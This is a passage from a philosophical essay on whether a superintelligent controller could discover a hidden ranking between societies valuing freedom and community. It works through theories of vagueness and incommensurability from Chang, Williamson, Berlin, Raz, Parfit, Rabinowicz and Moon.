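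Chang objects that people may settle borderline cases arbitrarily, but not hard cases. Suppose Jack and Jill are sorting people into bald and non-bald piles. If they put the same borderline man in different piles, they do not really disagree, and each could have tossed a coin. But if they have to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, they can disagree and give reasons. Chang concludes that this comparison is not a borderline case, and that the two artists are on a par.

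Elson replies that Jack and Jill can't agree that neither artist is more creative and then go on arguing about which one is. Two admissions officers might have one place left and two candidates, one with slightly higher test scores and the other with more hours of volunteering. Their instructions might be to admit the best candidate, or to admit the one with higher scores unless that person has "substantially fewer" hours of volunteering. Either way, once they agree that the instructions don't settle the matter, they have to pick someone.

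This answers Chang only for people who already agree that the case has no answer, and people who argue about freedom and community usually do not. But people also argue about borderline cases of plainly vague words when a lot depends on them, as when lawyers argue about whether a killing was murder. So the fact that an argument seems worth having is weak evidence that the case is not vague.

The argument from simplicity gives some reason to prefer the vagueness view, but it does not prove that every hard case is vague. Elson accepts that vagueness and a separate kind of incommensurability could both exist, and says only that believing in both is needlessly complicated.

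### Two theories of vagueness

Suppose that "better" is vague in hard cases. Whether there is anything for a superintelligence to discover then depends on the theory of vagueness.

Supervaluationism holds that there are many acceptable ways to make a vague word precise, which philosophers call sharpenings. For example, "bald" could mean having fewer than 1,000 hairs, or fewer than 1,001. A statement is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

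For the two societies, each weight between 1/3 and 1/2 can serve as a sharpening of "better". In the earlier example, a free society with a community score of 3 is better than the close-knit one only if w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Some acceptable weights are above that and others are below, so it is neither true nor false that the free society is better. If a small improvement raises its community score to 3.1, the threshold falls to about 0.42. Acceptable weights still lie on both sides, so the improvement does not settle the comparison.

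On each of these weights, though, either one society is better or the two are equally good. So it is true that one of these three relations holds, even though it is not true of any particular one that it holds. This sounds like a mistake about the word "or". Supervaluationists reply that we say the same about a borderline bald man: it is true that he is either bald or not bald, although neither description is true of him. The result also requires every sharpening to give a complete ranking, which Broome finds plausible but cannot prove.

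Epistemicism is the theory that vague words have sharp boundaries whose location we cannot know. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Timothy Williamson. On this view, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and every borderline statement is either true or false. If the same is true of "better", one weight is correct. If that weight is 0.4, the two societies are equally good when the free society's community score is 3⅓, and the free society is better when its score is higher.

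| Community score of the free society | Supervaluationism | Epistemicism, if the correct weight is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Worse | Worse |
| 3 | Neither true nor false that it is better | Worse, but we cannot know this |
| 3.5 | Neither true nor false that it is better | Better, but we cannot know this |
| 4 | Better | Better |

### Epistemicism and the small improvement argument

The philosophers Flanigan and Halstead applied epistemicism to the small improvement argument in 2018. They reworded its premises in terms of truth, so that "A is not better than B" becomes "it is not true that A is better than B". On supervaluationism, the original premise is neither true nor false in a borderline case, but the reworded one is true, because a statement with no truth value is not true. The reworded argument can therefore succeed. But it is still true that one of the three relations holds, so it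 is unclear whether a supervaluationist should call the options comparable.

If epistemicism is true, the rewording makes no difference, because every statement is either true or false. Flanigan and Halstead argue that the premises then can't all be true. People believe them because they can't tell which option is better and mistake that ignorance for the absence of a ranking. Forrester defends a similar conclusion.

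Epistemicism alone does not rule out incomparability, because there could be a zone of incomparability with sharp edges that nobody can find. Flanigan and Halstead give two reasons for doubting that there is such a zone. If any option on the line were exactly as good as the fixed one, everything above it would be better and everything below it worse, so there would be no zone. If no option were equally good, "equally good" would never have borderline cases. But even when people know everything relevant about two options, they often can't rule out that the two are equally good.

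Flanigan and Halstead's other reason resembles the chain-of-careers argument that Dorr and colleagues later used. A singer who barely counts as creative must be more creative than one who narrowly fails to, even if nobody can tell, so some pairs inside the supposed zone of incomparability are comparable. Flanigan and Halstead admit that the principle behind this argument fails on some theories of value, including one on which a good life may not be better than a life that is neither good, bad nor neutral.

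Their result depends on two assumptions that they do not defend in the paper: that the hard cases in small improvement arguments are borderline cases of vague words, and that epistemicism is true. They also assume that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways in which two options can compare. Elson's argument gives some support to the first assumption. Epistemicism is harder to accept, since most people find it incredible that one hair could make the difference between being bald and not bald.

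Flanigan and Halstead reply that rival views also have sharp boundaries, such as the edge of Broome's zone, and usually treat them as knowable. That edge seems as hard to locate as the point where baldness begins. This is a fair objection to the rivals they discuss, though a supervaluationist could say that the edge of the zone is also vague.

### Why people could not find the boundary

Someone who looks at a tree and guesses that it has exactly 10,000 leaves does not know this, even if she is right, because she could easily have made the same guess about a tree with 10,001. Domosławski's *The omniscient speaker puzzle* (2024) uses this example to explain Williamson's condition on knowledge, that a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Knowledge therefore needs a margin for error. The person looking at the tree can know that it has more than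 100 leaves and fewer than a million, because those beliefs would still be true if the number were slightly different.

A vague word could easily have had a slightly different meaning. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson compares two situations in which Jack has exactly the same hair. In one, people use "bald" as they do now, and Jack is just bald enough to count. In the other, the standard for "bald" is a little stricter, so "Jack is bald" is false. English speakers could not tell these two meanings apart. Someone who believes that Jack is bald could therefore easily have said something false with the same words, so she does not know that he is bald.

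On this account, the boundary of a vague word depends on how a whole community uses it, and tiny changes in use can move the boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to long-range weather, where a butterfly in Tokyo might help cause a tornado in Kansas.

Williamson needs to appeal to changes in meaning because an ordinary margin for error does not explain ignorance of things that could not have been otherwise. Dorr (2005) makes this point in *Williamson on Epistemicism* about whether 100 grains can make a heap. It probably applies to the two societies as well, since it is hard to see how they could have compared differently once both are fully described. But the sentence "the free society is better" could have meant something slightly different and been false.

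This makes the hidden ranking seem less important. If the correct weight is 0.4 only because of how people happen to use "better", a tiny change in how they talk could have made it 0.41 without changing what life is like in either society. A government seems to have little reason to care about that difference. Someone who loses her way of life could reasonably ask why her loss should depend on how people use a word.

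A believer in objective value could reply that "better" picks out a natural boundary, which does not move when people's use of the word changes slightly. The philosopher W. D. Hart argued that "heap" has such a boundary at four grains, since the smallest stable heap has three grains at the bottom and one on top. If "better" is like this, Williamson's account of vagueness does not explain why we can't tell how the goods rank. Our ignorance might then be curable, as the optimistic form of the ignorance reading requires, but someone would still have to show that such a boundary exists.

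### Asking an omniscient speaker

Williamson also used a thought experiment against theories that explain vagueness by the rules of language rather than by ignorance. Women stand in a line from two metres tall down to one metre, each very slightly shorter than the one before. An omniscient and cooperative speaker must say whether each woman is tall. The speaker says yes at first but must stop somewhere. Williamson argues that all such speakers would stop at the same woman if they were equally cautious in using whatever freedom the word allows. "Tall" would then have a boundary that they all know.

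Dorr considers a simpler version, in which each speaker has to say yes if an object is a heap and stay silent otherwise. If they all obey, they all respond in the same way. But if the object is borderline and there is no fact about whether it is a heap, there is also no fact about whether a speaker who says yes, or one who stays silent, has obeyed. So there is no reason to expect them all to respond in the same way.

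Hawthorne (2005), in *Vagueness and the mind of God*, asks what a supervaluationist should expect an omniscient speaker to say. According to the philosopher Elisa Paganini, his answer is that God, asked whether each woman in a series is tall, would give a clear yes for the first, and then answers that gradually sounded less like a yes until they clearly were not one. There would be no definite last yes, just as there is no definite last tall woman.

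Paganini thinks that a cooperative God would do something else. If a woman named Annie is definitely a borderline case, the most informative answer is that it is indeterminate whether she is tall, and mumbling would only hide this. But this policy does not work for the whole line, because the borderline cases have no clear beginning or end. The line must include a woman, whom Paganini calls Mary, about whom no definite answer is true. She is neither definitely tall, nor definitely not tall, nor definitely a borderline case, and further distinctions of this kind do not help.

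God's silence about women like Mary would be informative only if there were a rule for when to stay silent, and stating that rule would require something definitely true about those women. Paganini concludes that no speaker could be fully cooperative in this test, so its result cannot count for or against supervaluationism.

We could ask the same question about the line of free societies. If supervaluationism is true, an omniscient judge would say that the free society is worse when its community score is very low and better when it is very high. For scores in the middle, the judge would say that there is no definite answer. Near the edges of that middle range, if Paganini is right, the judge might have nothing definite to say at all. On this view, even a judge who knew all the facts could not always tell us which society was better.

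If epistemicism is true, an omniscient judge would know exactly where the boundary is. A puzzle by the philosopher Adam Sennet, which Domosławski discusses, shows what such a judge might be like. In one community, people count as rich if they have at least $40,000. A man named Barney knows every use of the word "rich" and how those uses fix its meaning. Whenever someone speaks in a way that would move the boundary, Barney gets someone to say something that moves it back.

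So the boundary could not easily have been anywhere else. But Jessica, who knows nothing about Barney's scheme, still does not know where it is, even if she guesses right. This is a problem for epistemicists who explain all such ignorance by how easily meanings shift. Domosławski suggests several replies. One is that Jessica is guessing and could easily have guessed a different number. Another is that "rich" is not really vague in this community, although everyone except Barney has good reason to think it is.

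Barney knows the boundary, and if he told people where he was holding it, they would know it too. So someone who knew enough about people's language might be able to find a boundary in it, even if ordinary speakers never could by inquiry. A powerful controller might try to copy Barney by managing how people use "better". But it would be helping to set the boundary as well as reporting it, and people could object to the management as much as to the ranking.

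### A mind that is only much better than ours

An omniscient judge knows by definition where the boundary is, if there is one. This does not show that a mind without omniscience, such as a superintelligence, could work out where it is from evidence.

To find the boundary of "better" as Barney might, a superintelligence would need to know how people use the word and how they would use it in situations that never arise. It would also need an exact theory of how this use determines the word's meaning. It could collect far more evidence about language than any linguist, but nobody has such a theory, and it is unclear how anyone would test one. Two theories could agree on every clear case and put the boundary in slightly different places.

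A weather forecaster can compare a forecast with what happens, but no one can check a judgment about a borderline case this way. If a controller decides that the free society is worse and builds the close-knit one, it can check its predictions about loneliness or how many people leave. It will not observe whether 0.4 was the correct weight. Greater intelligence might still narrow its margin for error and let it correctly classify some cases that people find borderline, but there is no good reason to think that the margin would shrink to zero.

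Williamson allows that there might be "bizarre creatures" whose minds made them believe the truth about a borderline case, and who could not easily have believed anything false in a similar way. They might know something that we cannot. But their use of the vague word would differ from ours, and it might be unclear to us whether they meant the same thing by it. If a superintelligence said that the free society was better, and nobody could follow its reasons, people would have the same doubt about what it meant by "better".

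On epistemicism, then, people who rely on their own understanding of the word cannot overcome this ignorance, but some possible minds might. The reply from superior wisdom works only if a superintelligence is one of those minds, and being much better than people at science or moral argument does not guarantee that it is.

### What a controller could do with its knowledge

If supervaluationism is true, a controller that learned everything about the two societies and about the word "better" would find no verdict, because none exists. It could still correct people who misjudge which comparisons are hard. In the cases that really are hard, it could only stipulate a precise meaning for "better".

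Governments often do this for good reasons. A law may set the age of adulthood at eighteen because officials need a clear rule, but the lawmakers have not discovered when childhood ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about a man with two heads who loses one of them. Someone could stipulate that "decapitate" means removing a head, and then say that he has been decapitated, but this would change the subject.

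A controller that set the weight at 0.4 would also be making a choice. The free society with a community score of 3 comes out worse at that weight but better at 0.45, which is just as acceptable. The controller might have good reasons for choosing 0.4, such as keeping the peace or following a vote. Those reasons could justify the policy without showing that the free society was worse, and the controller's wisdom about values would not have settled the question.

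If epistemicism is true, the controller's verdict would be right or wrong. In a hard case that it could not settle, it could still estimate probabilities. If it thought that every weight between 1/3 and 1/2 was equally likely to be correct, it would put the chance that this free society was better at about 43 per cent. A different spread of probabilities could favour the free society, but with this one the controller might reasonably choose the close-knit society. By its own estimate, it would then have about a 43 per cent chance of having chosen the worse society, and it could not learn from later events whether it had.

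## The view that some goods have no ranking to be known

During the Second World War, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had to choose between joining the French resistance in England and staying in France to look after his elderly mother. Andersson and Herlitz write in *Value Incommensurability* that asking friends or experts would not settle which duty matters more. That is plausible, but the friends and experts might have been as ignorant as he was. On the value reading, even someone who knew everything about the two duties would find no ranking, because none exists. Defenders of this view give very different reasons for it, and they disagree about what such a person would find instead.

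### Berlin on harmony and ranking

In an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988, Isaiah Berlin described an ideal that he found in most of the great Western philosophers and accepted as a young man. According to this ideal, every genuine question has one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. In morals, they would form a picture of the perfect life, like the pieces of a jigsaw.

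People could believe this even if they thought they might be too weak, sinful or stupid to find the answers themselves. On this view, the answers still had to exist, and if no human or angel knew them, God did. The reply from superior wisdom has the same form, with a superintelligence in God's place.

Berlin began to doubt the ideal when he read Machiavelli, who wanted to restore a state like the Roman Republic. Such a state needs brave, proud and forceful citizens, and people who practise Christian humility and accept suffering will not build it. Machiavelli did not condemn the Christian virtues, but he held that nobody could combine them with the Roman ones, and he recognised no higher standard for choosing between them. Berlin argues at length that some ways of life cannot be combined, and much more briefly that there is no standard for choosing between them.

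Some goods conflict because of what they are. In a 1982 letter to the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, collected in *More Explaining*, Berlin gives the example of spontaneity and careful planning, which no social reform could unite because the idea of planned spontaneity makes no sense. He insists that only some conflicts are like this. Someone who can't become both a doctor and an athlete may just lack money, and that can change.

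A perfect knower could not remove a conceptual conflict between goods. Berlin considers whether all good things might harmonize in some perfect world beyond our understanding. He answers that the names of these goods would mean something different there, so the harmony would not be between the goods we know.

This is a strong argument against harmony, but it gives no reason to think that the goods lack a ranking. A mind that knew that spontaneity and planning were incompatible could still know which was worth more. As Chang notes, Berlin used "incommensurable" for goods that people cannot fully realise together. One of Berlin's best-known examples suggests a ranking. He says that total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs, and most people conclude that the lambs' lives matter more than the wolves' liberty.

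Berlin says in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* that human goals are "not all of them commensurable". He objects to the idea of grading all values on one scale and finding the highest by inspection, as if we could make moral decisions with a slide rule. He also thinks that clear and certain answers would be impossible in principle, even among people who were wholly good, rational and clear in their ideas. In the 1988 address, he agrees with the philosopher Giambattista Vico that there is no ladder from ancient cultures to modern ones, so it would be absurd to call Racine a better poet than Sophocles.

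His main argument for these claims is that a single scale would contradict our knowledge that people are free agents. This is unconvincing because people can choose freely between options they know to be ranked, as smokers do. The slide rule comparison also conflates two claims that the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished. The first is that no single currency measures every value, and the second is that some conflicts can't be rationally resolved by appeal to any value. Options can be ranked without the common currency that a slide rule needs.

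Berlin thought that some comparisons could be settled. He put avoiding extreme suffering first, refused any compromise over slavery or torture for pleasure, and accepted that some claims are stronger than others in a particular situation, but he denied that the resulting priorities could be final. His view is therefore a stronger objection to a value-setter, which applies one fixed ranking to everyone, than to a government that weighs freedom and community case by case.

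On Berlin's view, a perfect knower would understand why people live by each of these goods and which of them exclude each other. It might also know what to do in a particular case. It would not know a final ranking of goods and would have nowhere to look for one, since ultimate values, as Berlin told Parekh, are not in a "Platonic heaven" and are not independent of human choices. But human choices might themselves supply a ranking. Berlin's writings don't resolve this difficulty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there are "many ambiguities and even obscurities" in his statement of value pluralism.

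### Goods that people refuse to exchange

Raz gave a more definite reason why a ranking might be missing. He argued that refusing to rank certain goods may be part of having them. Chang (2001) sets out and criticises Raz's argument in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*.

Suppose a billionaire offers someone a million dollars to end a friendship. Most people would refuse and resent the suggestion that they might accept. Raz thinks these reactions are part of friendship, because social conventions help to determine what friendship is. The same people may still move to a distant city for a better-paid job, even if they lose a friend as a result. Taking the job does not show the disrespect that taking the billionaire's money would.

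Raz then argues that someone who reacts like this must believe friendship and money to be incomparable. If she thought the friendship was worth less than the money, or exactly as much, her refusal would not express a high regard for it. If she thought it was worth more, she should be glad to buy a friend, and people aren't willing to do that either. Raz concludes that only people who believe the two are incomparable can have friends.

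He does not think there is a further question about whether the belief is correct. Someone who says that money matters more to him than friends has made no mistake, provided he realises that he is incapable of friendship. The two goods are incomparable for people who take part in friendship, but may be comparable for others. A perfect knower would know what friendship requires of friends, but would find no ranking that held from every point of view.

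Members of the close-knit society may similarly feel that anyone who would give up the community for enough personal freedom never really belonged to it. If part of belonging is refusing to compare community with freedom, a controller could compare the two societies only as an outsider.

Chang's objections to Raz are strong. A person can surely judge that her friendship with Eve is worth more than a dollar and still be Eve's friend. And if someone has never thought about whether friendship and money are comparable, her answer when a philosopher asks can hardly determine whether all her past friendships were real.

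Incomparability is also symmetrical. If friendship is incomparable with money, then money is incomparable with friendship, so it is hard to see how believing this could express a special regard for friendship. When people call a great pianist's performance "incomparable", they mean that it is far better than other performances.

Chang adds that a ranking could explain the refusals. People might think it best to avoid trading friends for money, second best to have the friendship and worst to have the money. Raz accepted that this was consistent but denied that people think this way. If they did, he argued, they would regard those who pursue money instead of friends as acting against reason, and most people do not. Chang replies that in some cases they should regard this pursuit as against reason. Someone who has the necessities of life but no friends, and has an equal chance of gaining friends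 or luxuries, would be making a mistake if she pursued the luxuries. And a lonely man with a yacht might rightly accept God's offer to exchange it for a past shared with a friend.

Chang proposes "emphatic" comparability in place of incomparability. The friendship with Eve is emphatically better than a million dollars if it is better than that sum and any larger one. This is not true of every friendship. Chang thinks a million dollars' worth of ordinary goods would be better than a slightly awkward acquaintance with the local butcher, which is also a friendship of a kind.

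These objections seem to me decisive against Raz's claim about what friends must believe, but they do not rank the two societies. Emphatic comparability applies where one good is clearly higher than the other, and few people think freedom is a minor good compared with community, or the reverse.

### Comparisons that serve no purpose

Elizabeth Anderson holds that something is good, roughly, if it is rational to value it, for example by loving, respecting or admiring it. Judgments that compare values must also guide some attitude or action. If there is no good reason to compare the overall value of two things, the comparison has no practical function, and Anderson concludes that no such comparison is true and that the things are incomparable.

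She describes several ways this can happen. A ranking of the ten billion greatest artworks of all time would interest only snobs. In some choices it makes sense to leave room for whims and moods. And some goods play such different roles in our thinking that comparing them is incoherent. A person who has to choose between helping her mother and keeping a friendship asks what she owes her mother and her friend. She does not put her mother's life and the friendship on a common scale, and Anderson thinks doing so would misrepresent the kinds of love involved.

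Chang replies that almost any comparison could have a point. Nobody normally needs to compare a clumsy poem with subway graffiti, but the judge of a youth art contest might. Someone may choose a dessert on a whim and still have reason to compare the nutritional value of the cake and the mousse. As for the mother and the friend, Anderson assumes that a comparison needs a common unit, or that people who compare goods must be trying to produce as much value as possible. But a friendship is better than a stick of bubble gum even if no unit measures both, and someone can judge that one action fulfils her duties better than another without trying to maximise anything.

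A value-setter makes Anderson's position more awkward. It must decide which of the two societies to build, so it has a practical use for comparing them. On her principle, giving it this job might create the reason to compare that was missing before. Anderson could answer that a use counts only if there is good reason to have the project at all, and that nobody should rank whole ways of life for everyone. But this answer relies on an objection to the project to explain why there is no ranking, so it isn't available to someone who wants to use incommensurability to show that the project is wrong.

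On Anderson's account, a perfect knower would know every reason people have for comparing two goods. If there were no such reasons, it would have nothing further to discover about which good was better. This clearly explains how two goods could have no ranking, but the explanation depends on accepting her whole theory of value.

### Parfit's imprecision

Parfit (2016) argues in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* that some comparisons have no precise ranking because of the facts themselves. If two pains are equally intense and one lasts twice as long, it may be exactly twice as bad. But when two pains differ greatly in both length and intensity, Parfit thinks no scale settles how much length counts against intensity, so there is no precise truth about which is worse or by how much. Similarly, five minutes of ecstasy could not be exactly 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement.

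Parfit then considers whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Scientists can be compared with composers, since Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, and Einstein than many bad composers. These examples would persuade someone who thought such comparisons impossible, but that person would not start to think that Einstein and Bach might be precisely equal. Parfit concludes that they are most plausibly "imprecisely equally great".

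Parfit thinks people resist this because they picture value as a line on which each thing has an exact position. On this picture, if one thing starts out better than another and slowly declines until it is the worse of the two, it must at some point exactly equal the other. Parfit replies that two very different things could never be precisely equal, so the picture must be wrong.

Imprecise equality is also not transitive, unlike ordinary equality. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, even though the first writer's life is worse than the second's. Parfit (2017) points out in *Responses* that something can therefore be better in one way and no worse in any other without being better overall. A value-setter that checked only whether each reform made things worse could move from a free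 society to a close-knit one, then to a slightly less free version of the first, and end up with a worse society than it started with.

Parfit also allows that the edges of imprecision are indeterminate. There may be musical careers between those that are imprecisely equal to a legal career and those that are better, for which neither description is definitely true. His view therefore allows the blurred edges that Broome thought a zone of incommensurability could not have.

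Parfit's argument is weaker against someone who thinks that one of the options is better. Einstein and Bach may not be able to be precisely equal, but the ignorance reading rarely depends on exact ties. Parfit also gives examples that have nothing to do with value, such as comparing how untidy two rooms are or how hard two mountains are to climb. These make imprecision seem familiar, but a defender of the vagueness view will say that "untidy" is vague in just the way "balder" was for Hank and Henry. Parfit denies outright that the imprecision comes from vague concepts, but it is hard to see how anyone could show this from the examples alone.

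If he is right, though, a perfect knower could fully answer the question of how the two societies compare by saying that they are imprecisely equal.

### Chang's fourth relation

Parity resembles imprecise equality, but Chang believes it departs further from common assumptions about value. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang says most people assume that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only basic relations, and that units can measure any difference in value that has a size. Imprecision conflicts only with the assumption about units. For example, achieving a lifetime's goal does far more for a person's well-being than a gourmet meal, but the difference isn't 9.23 units or any other number of units. Parity conflicts with both assumptions. Chang argues that Parfit's imprecise equality is not really a kind of equality, and that he should accept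 parity instead.

Her main argument that hard cases are comparable is the chaining argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. It goes as follows:

1. Imagine a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative.
2. Mozart is therefore comparable with the last sculptor.
3. A small difference in one respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before.
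4. So Mozart is comparable with the next sculptor up, and with the one after that, all the way back to Michelangelo.

If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, but neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, they must be related in a fourth way, called parity.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning works like the sorites paradox about the end of childhood. If "comparable with" is vague, step 3 may seem true of each neighbouring pair of sculptors and still be false. Chang recognises this danger and argues that her case is different. But someone who believes in incomparability already thinks that comparability ends somewhere along the series, and so has little reason to accept step 3.

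Another difficulty is that, somewhere in the series, Mozart must stop being more creative than the sculptor and start being on a par with him. If a small difference can have that effect, we need to know why it could not also make the two incomparable. Chang could reply that moving from one positive relation to another is a less drastic change than losing all of them, just as a small improvement can turn "worse" into "equally good". That reply is reasonable, but it makes step 3 look more like part of her theory than independent evidence for it.

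The chaining argument also can't refute the ignorance reading, because that reading already accepts that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. To refute it, Chang needs the premises of the small improvement argument, which *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) defends with cases in which people have authority over the answer. One is like the earlier coffee and tea case, but with a lemon sorbet and an apple pie that is improved by a little cream. The taster is the judge of how things taste to her right now, so it is hard to believe that there is a hidden ranking. The same may be true when a patient has to say whether a week of severe pain or a year of moderate headaches would hurt more.

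No one has this sort of authority over which of two societies is better. Chang suggests that once we accept that some hard cases do not come from ignorance, we may extend the explanation to others. She also argues that we do not need knowledge to decide what to do. We need only practical certainty, which is enough confidence to act given the stakes. A person on her way to work can be practically certain that she turned off the kitchen lights, and she can likewise be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good.

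But Chang accepts that higher stakes require more confidence. A parent who wonders whether she left a baby in a hot car needs to be much surer than someone who wonders whether she left the lights on. By the same standard, saying that two forms of society have no ranking requires more confidence than saying it about two desserts, because the form of society would shape millions of lives. At those stakes, neither a pluralist nor a value-setter can easily claim practical certainty.

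If Chang is right, a perfect knower would report that the two societies are on a par. This answer would be complete, even though it favours neither society.

### When reason permits either preference

Many people think that value depends in some way on attitudes, as Berlin's remark about human choices suggests. This can seem to threaten the value reading. Each person might have a complete ranking of societies, and a superintelligence could learn all of these rankings. If value comes from attitudes, it may then seem that the ranking of societies by value must be complete too.

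Wlodek Rabinowicz's account shows why this does not follow. On his view, value depends on which attitudes are rationally required or permitted, regardless of the attitudes people actually have. Faced with two options, a person can prefer one, prefer the other, be indifferent, or have no settled attitude. One or more of these four responses may be rationally permissible. That gives 15 possible combinations of permissible responses, so his account allows 15 possible value relations.

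The free society is better if reason requires people to prefer it. The two are on a par if reason permits preferring either one, and equally good if reason permits only indifference.

In the earlier example, the free society scores 9 for freedom and 3 for community, and the close-knit society scores 5 and 6. Suppose that reason permits people to put any weight between 1/3 and 1/2 on freedom and the rest on community. Ann puts 0.4 on freedom, which gives the free society 5.4 and the close-knit one 5.6, so she prefers the close-knit society. Ben puts 0.45 on freedom, which gives the free society 5.7 and the close-knit one 5.55, so he prefers the free society. Both have complete rankings and neither has made a mistake. Since reason requires neither preference, neither society is better.

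If the free society's community score rises to 3.1, everyone has to prefer the improved society to the original free society, so it is better than the original. But Ann gives the improved society 5.46 and may still prefer the close-knit society, so the improved society is not better than the close-knit one. All the premises of the small improvement argument are true.

The calculation is the same as for supervaluationism, but the weights now represent ways of caring about freedom and community that reason permits, not ways to make a vague word precise. On this view, it is false that the free society is better, whereas under supervaluationism it was neither true nor false. A perfect knower could list every person's ranking and every permitted ranking, and would see that the permitted rankings disagree.

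The logical objection from Dorr and colleagues concerns cases in which reason permits preferring X or being indifferent, but not preferring Y, so it does not arise for this pair. A defender of the account still has to deal with those cases, perhaps by changing the definition of "at least as good as".

Rabinowicz's account gives a consistent way for value to depend on attitudes while some goods have no ranking, but it does not show that reason is this permissive. Someone who accepts the ignorance reading can still say that exactly one weight is correct and that either Ann or Ben is wrong, though neither can tell.

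### Loss after a choice

Many people find the experience of choosing the most persuasive evidence that some goods have no ranking. Berlin says that we are "doomed to choose" and that any choice may bring a loss we cannot repair. Someone who leaves her friends for a thrilling job in a distant city may miss them for years, and nothing in the new job makes up for it. It can seem that she would have nothing to regret if the job had simply been better.

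But she could miss her friends even if the job was better. Griffin's point about ice cream suggested this, and Chang explains why it holds more widely. If two goods are not substitutes, a person who chooses one loses something the other cannot replace, even if one of them is better overall. Swapping a ten-pound note for a twenty leaves nothing to regret because the notes are good in the same way, whereas the new job and the old friends are good in different ways.

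Even monists may be able to explain regret. Chang cites the philosopher Michael Stocker, who argued that a single value can have distinct aspects. The sudden thrill of good news and the slow enjoyment of an afternoon on the beach are both pleasures, but having one does not give a person the other. Stocker and the philosopher Thomas Hurka have argued that it can therefore be rational to regret missing a lesser pleasure, even if pleasure is the only good. If they are right, regret is not evidence that there are several basic goods, let alone that some goods have no ranking.

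Pluralists might answer by looking more closely at what people regret. Someone who chose the better option can miss what she gave up and still know why she gave it up. In a hard case, she can't say that what she gained was worth more, and she couldn't have said so if she had chosen differently. This differs from ordinary regret, but the ignorance reading explains the difference equally well, because a person who doesn't know the ranking would be in the same position.

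They would do better to rest their case on small improvements, or on a theory of value such as Rabinowicz's, and to use loss to show that something can still go wrong after a correct choice. Suppose the close-knit society is better and a controller knows it. People who valued their independence would still lose it, and living in a better society would not give it back.

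## Whether anyone could tell a hidden ranking from a missing one

A person who compares the two societies and can't rank them would have the same experience whether the ranking was hidden from her or didn't exist. Moon (2018), in *Value Incommensurability and Practical Reason*, calls options ontologically incommensurable if they have no ranking, and epistemically incommensurable if they have one that the chooser can't discover, however hard she tries. Moon thinks that both kinds probably occur and that people can rarely tell which they face.

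### Why the standard examples leave the question open

Raz wrote that the incommensurability of the careers in law and music hardly needed arguing. Moon replies that good features combine in complicated ways, so people may well not know what they add up to. Poor grammar usually makes a novel worse, but it improves *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, where Mark Twain uses it to show how people talk. Confidence makes a teacher better up to a point, but too much makes her worse. Moon compares such features to drugs that are harmless alone but toxic together. Someone could therefore know every feature of two careers and still not know how those features combine.

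The weighted sum used for the two societies leaves all this out. If the value of extra freedom depends on how much community people already have, a judge has to learn much more than one weight.

Chang gives a harder example, in which a philosophy department's hiring committee compares the talent of two candidates. Its members read everything, collect opinions from around the world and argue at length. They all conclude that neither candidate is more talented and that the two are not equally talented. Anyone who believes in a hidden ranking has to explain why so many careful people make the same mistake. Moon's explanation is that none of them knows how originality, rigour and the other qualities combine into talent. He adds that their agreement is good evidence for their verdict only if experts who know all the facts often agree in this way, and for the same reasons. Members who reach the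 verdict for different reasons disagree about how the qualities combine.

This is a fair reply, but experts who lack knowledge ought to say that they don't know, and Chang's committee makes a stronger claim. Moon has to assume that people easily confuse the two claims, which is plausible but needs evidence.

Chang also relies on cases of taste, such as the coffee and the jasmine tea, in which the drinker's own judgment is supposed to settle what tastes better to her. Moon describes a man at a brewery who takes one sip of a porter and one of a Belgian tripel and judges the tripel better. After drinking a pint of each, he decides he was wrong. If his judgment had made the tripel better, he could not have been wrong. His taste may have changed during the evening, but Moon thinks it is at least sometimes more natural to say that the early judgment was a mistake.

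Moon concludes that a chooser should give some probability to each kind of incommensurability. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't settle whether the probability of a hidden ranking is 1 per cent or 80 per cent.

### Choosing without knowing which case it is

Moon also says that in the meantime, if two rules might apply and one is stricter, the chooser should follow the stricter one, because she will then satisfy both. For hidden rankings he defends maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst possible result is best.

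Suppose a prize committee must choose among three novels. Novel A seems incommensurable with both B and C, and B is slightly better than C. If A has no ranking against the others, the committee may choose A or B, on the view that an option is permissible when nothing is better than it. If the ranking is hidden, A might be the worst of the three. B can't be the worst, because C is always below it, so maximin selects B. Moon concludes that the committee must choose B, even if it thinks a hidden ranking very unlikely. He finds that the rule for hidden rankings is always at least as strict as the rule for missing ones, so a chooser can act as if a ranking exists.

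Under Moon's rule, options nobody wants can decide the result. When the two societies are the only options, the rule permits either. If someone adds a slightly worse version of the free society, the rule requires the original free society, and if someone adds a slightly worse close-knit society instead, it requires the original close-knit one. A controller that drew up its own list could therefore get whichever answer it wanted. Moon's advice might still suit a prize committee with a fixed shortlist, but it is a poor guide for choosing how everyone will live.

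### Small improvements as knowledge grows

The two readings differ on what should happen as a judge learns more. In the earlier example, weights on freedom between 1/3 and 1/2 left the comparison open whenever the free society's community score was between 2 and 4. If better evidence narrows the weights to between 0.39 and 0.41, the open range shrinks to roughly 3.2 to 3.4. If a ranking exists and our ignorance is curable, the range should keep shrinking until even a tiny improvement settles the comparison. If there is no ranking, the range should stop shrinking while some improvements still leave the comparison open.

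A range that shrank almost to nothing would be good evidence of a ranking if learning caused it to shrink, but people can also become decisive by making up their minds. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. Her choice looks the same whether she preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or deliberated until she formed a new preference.

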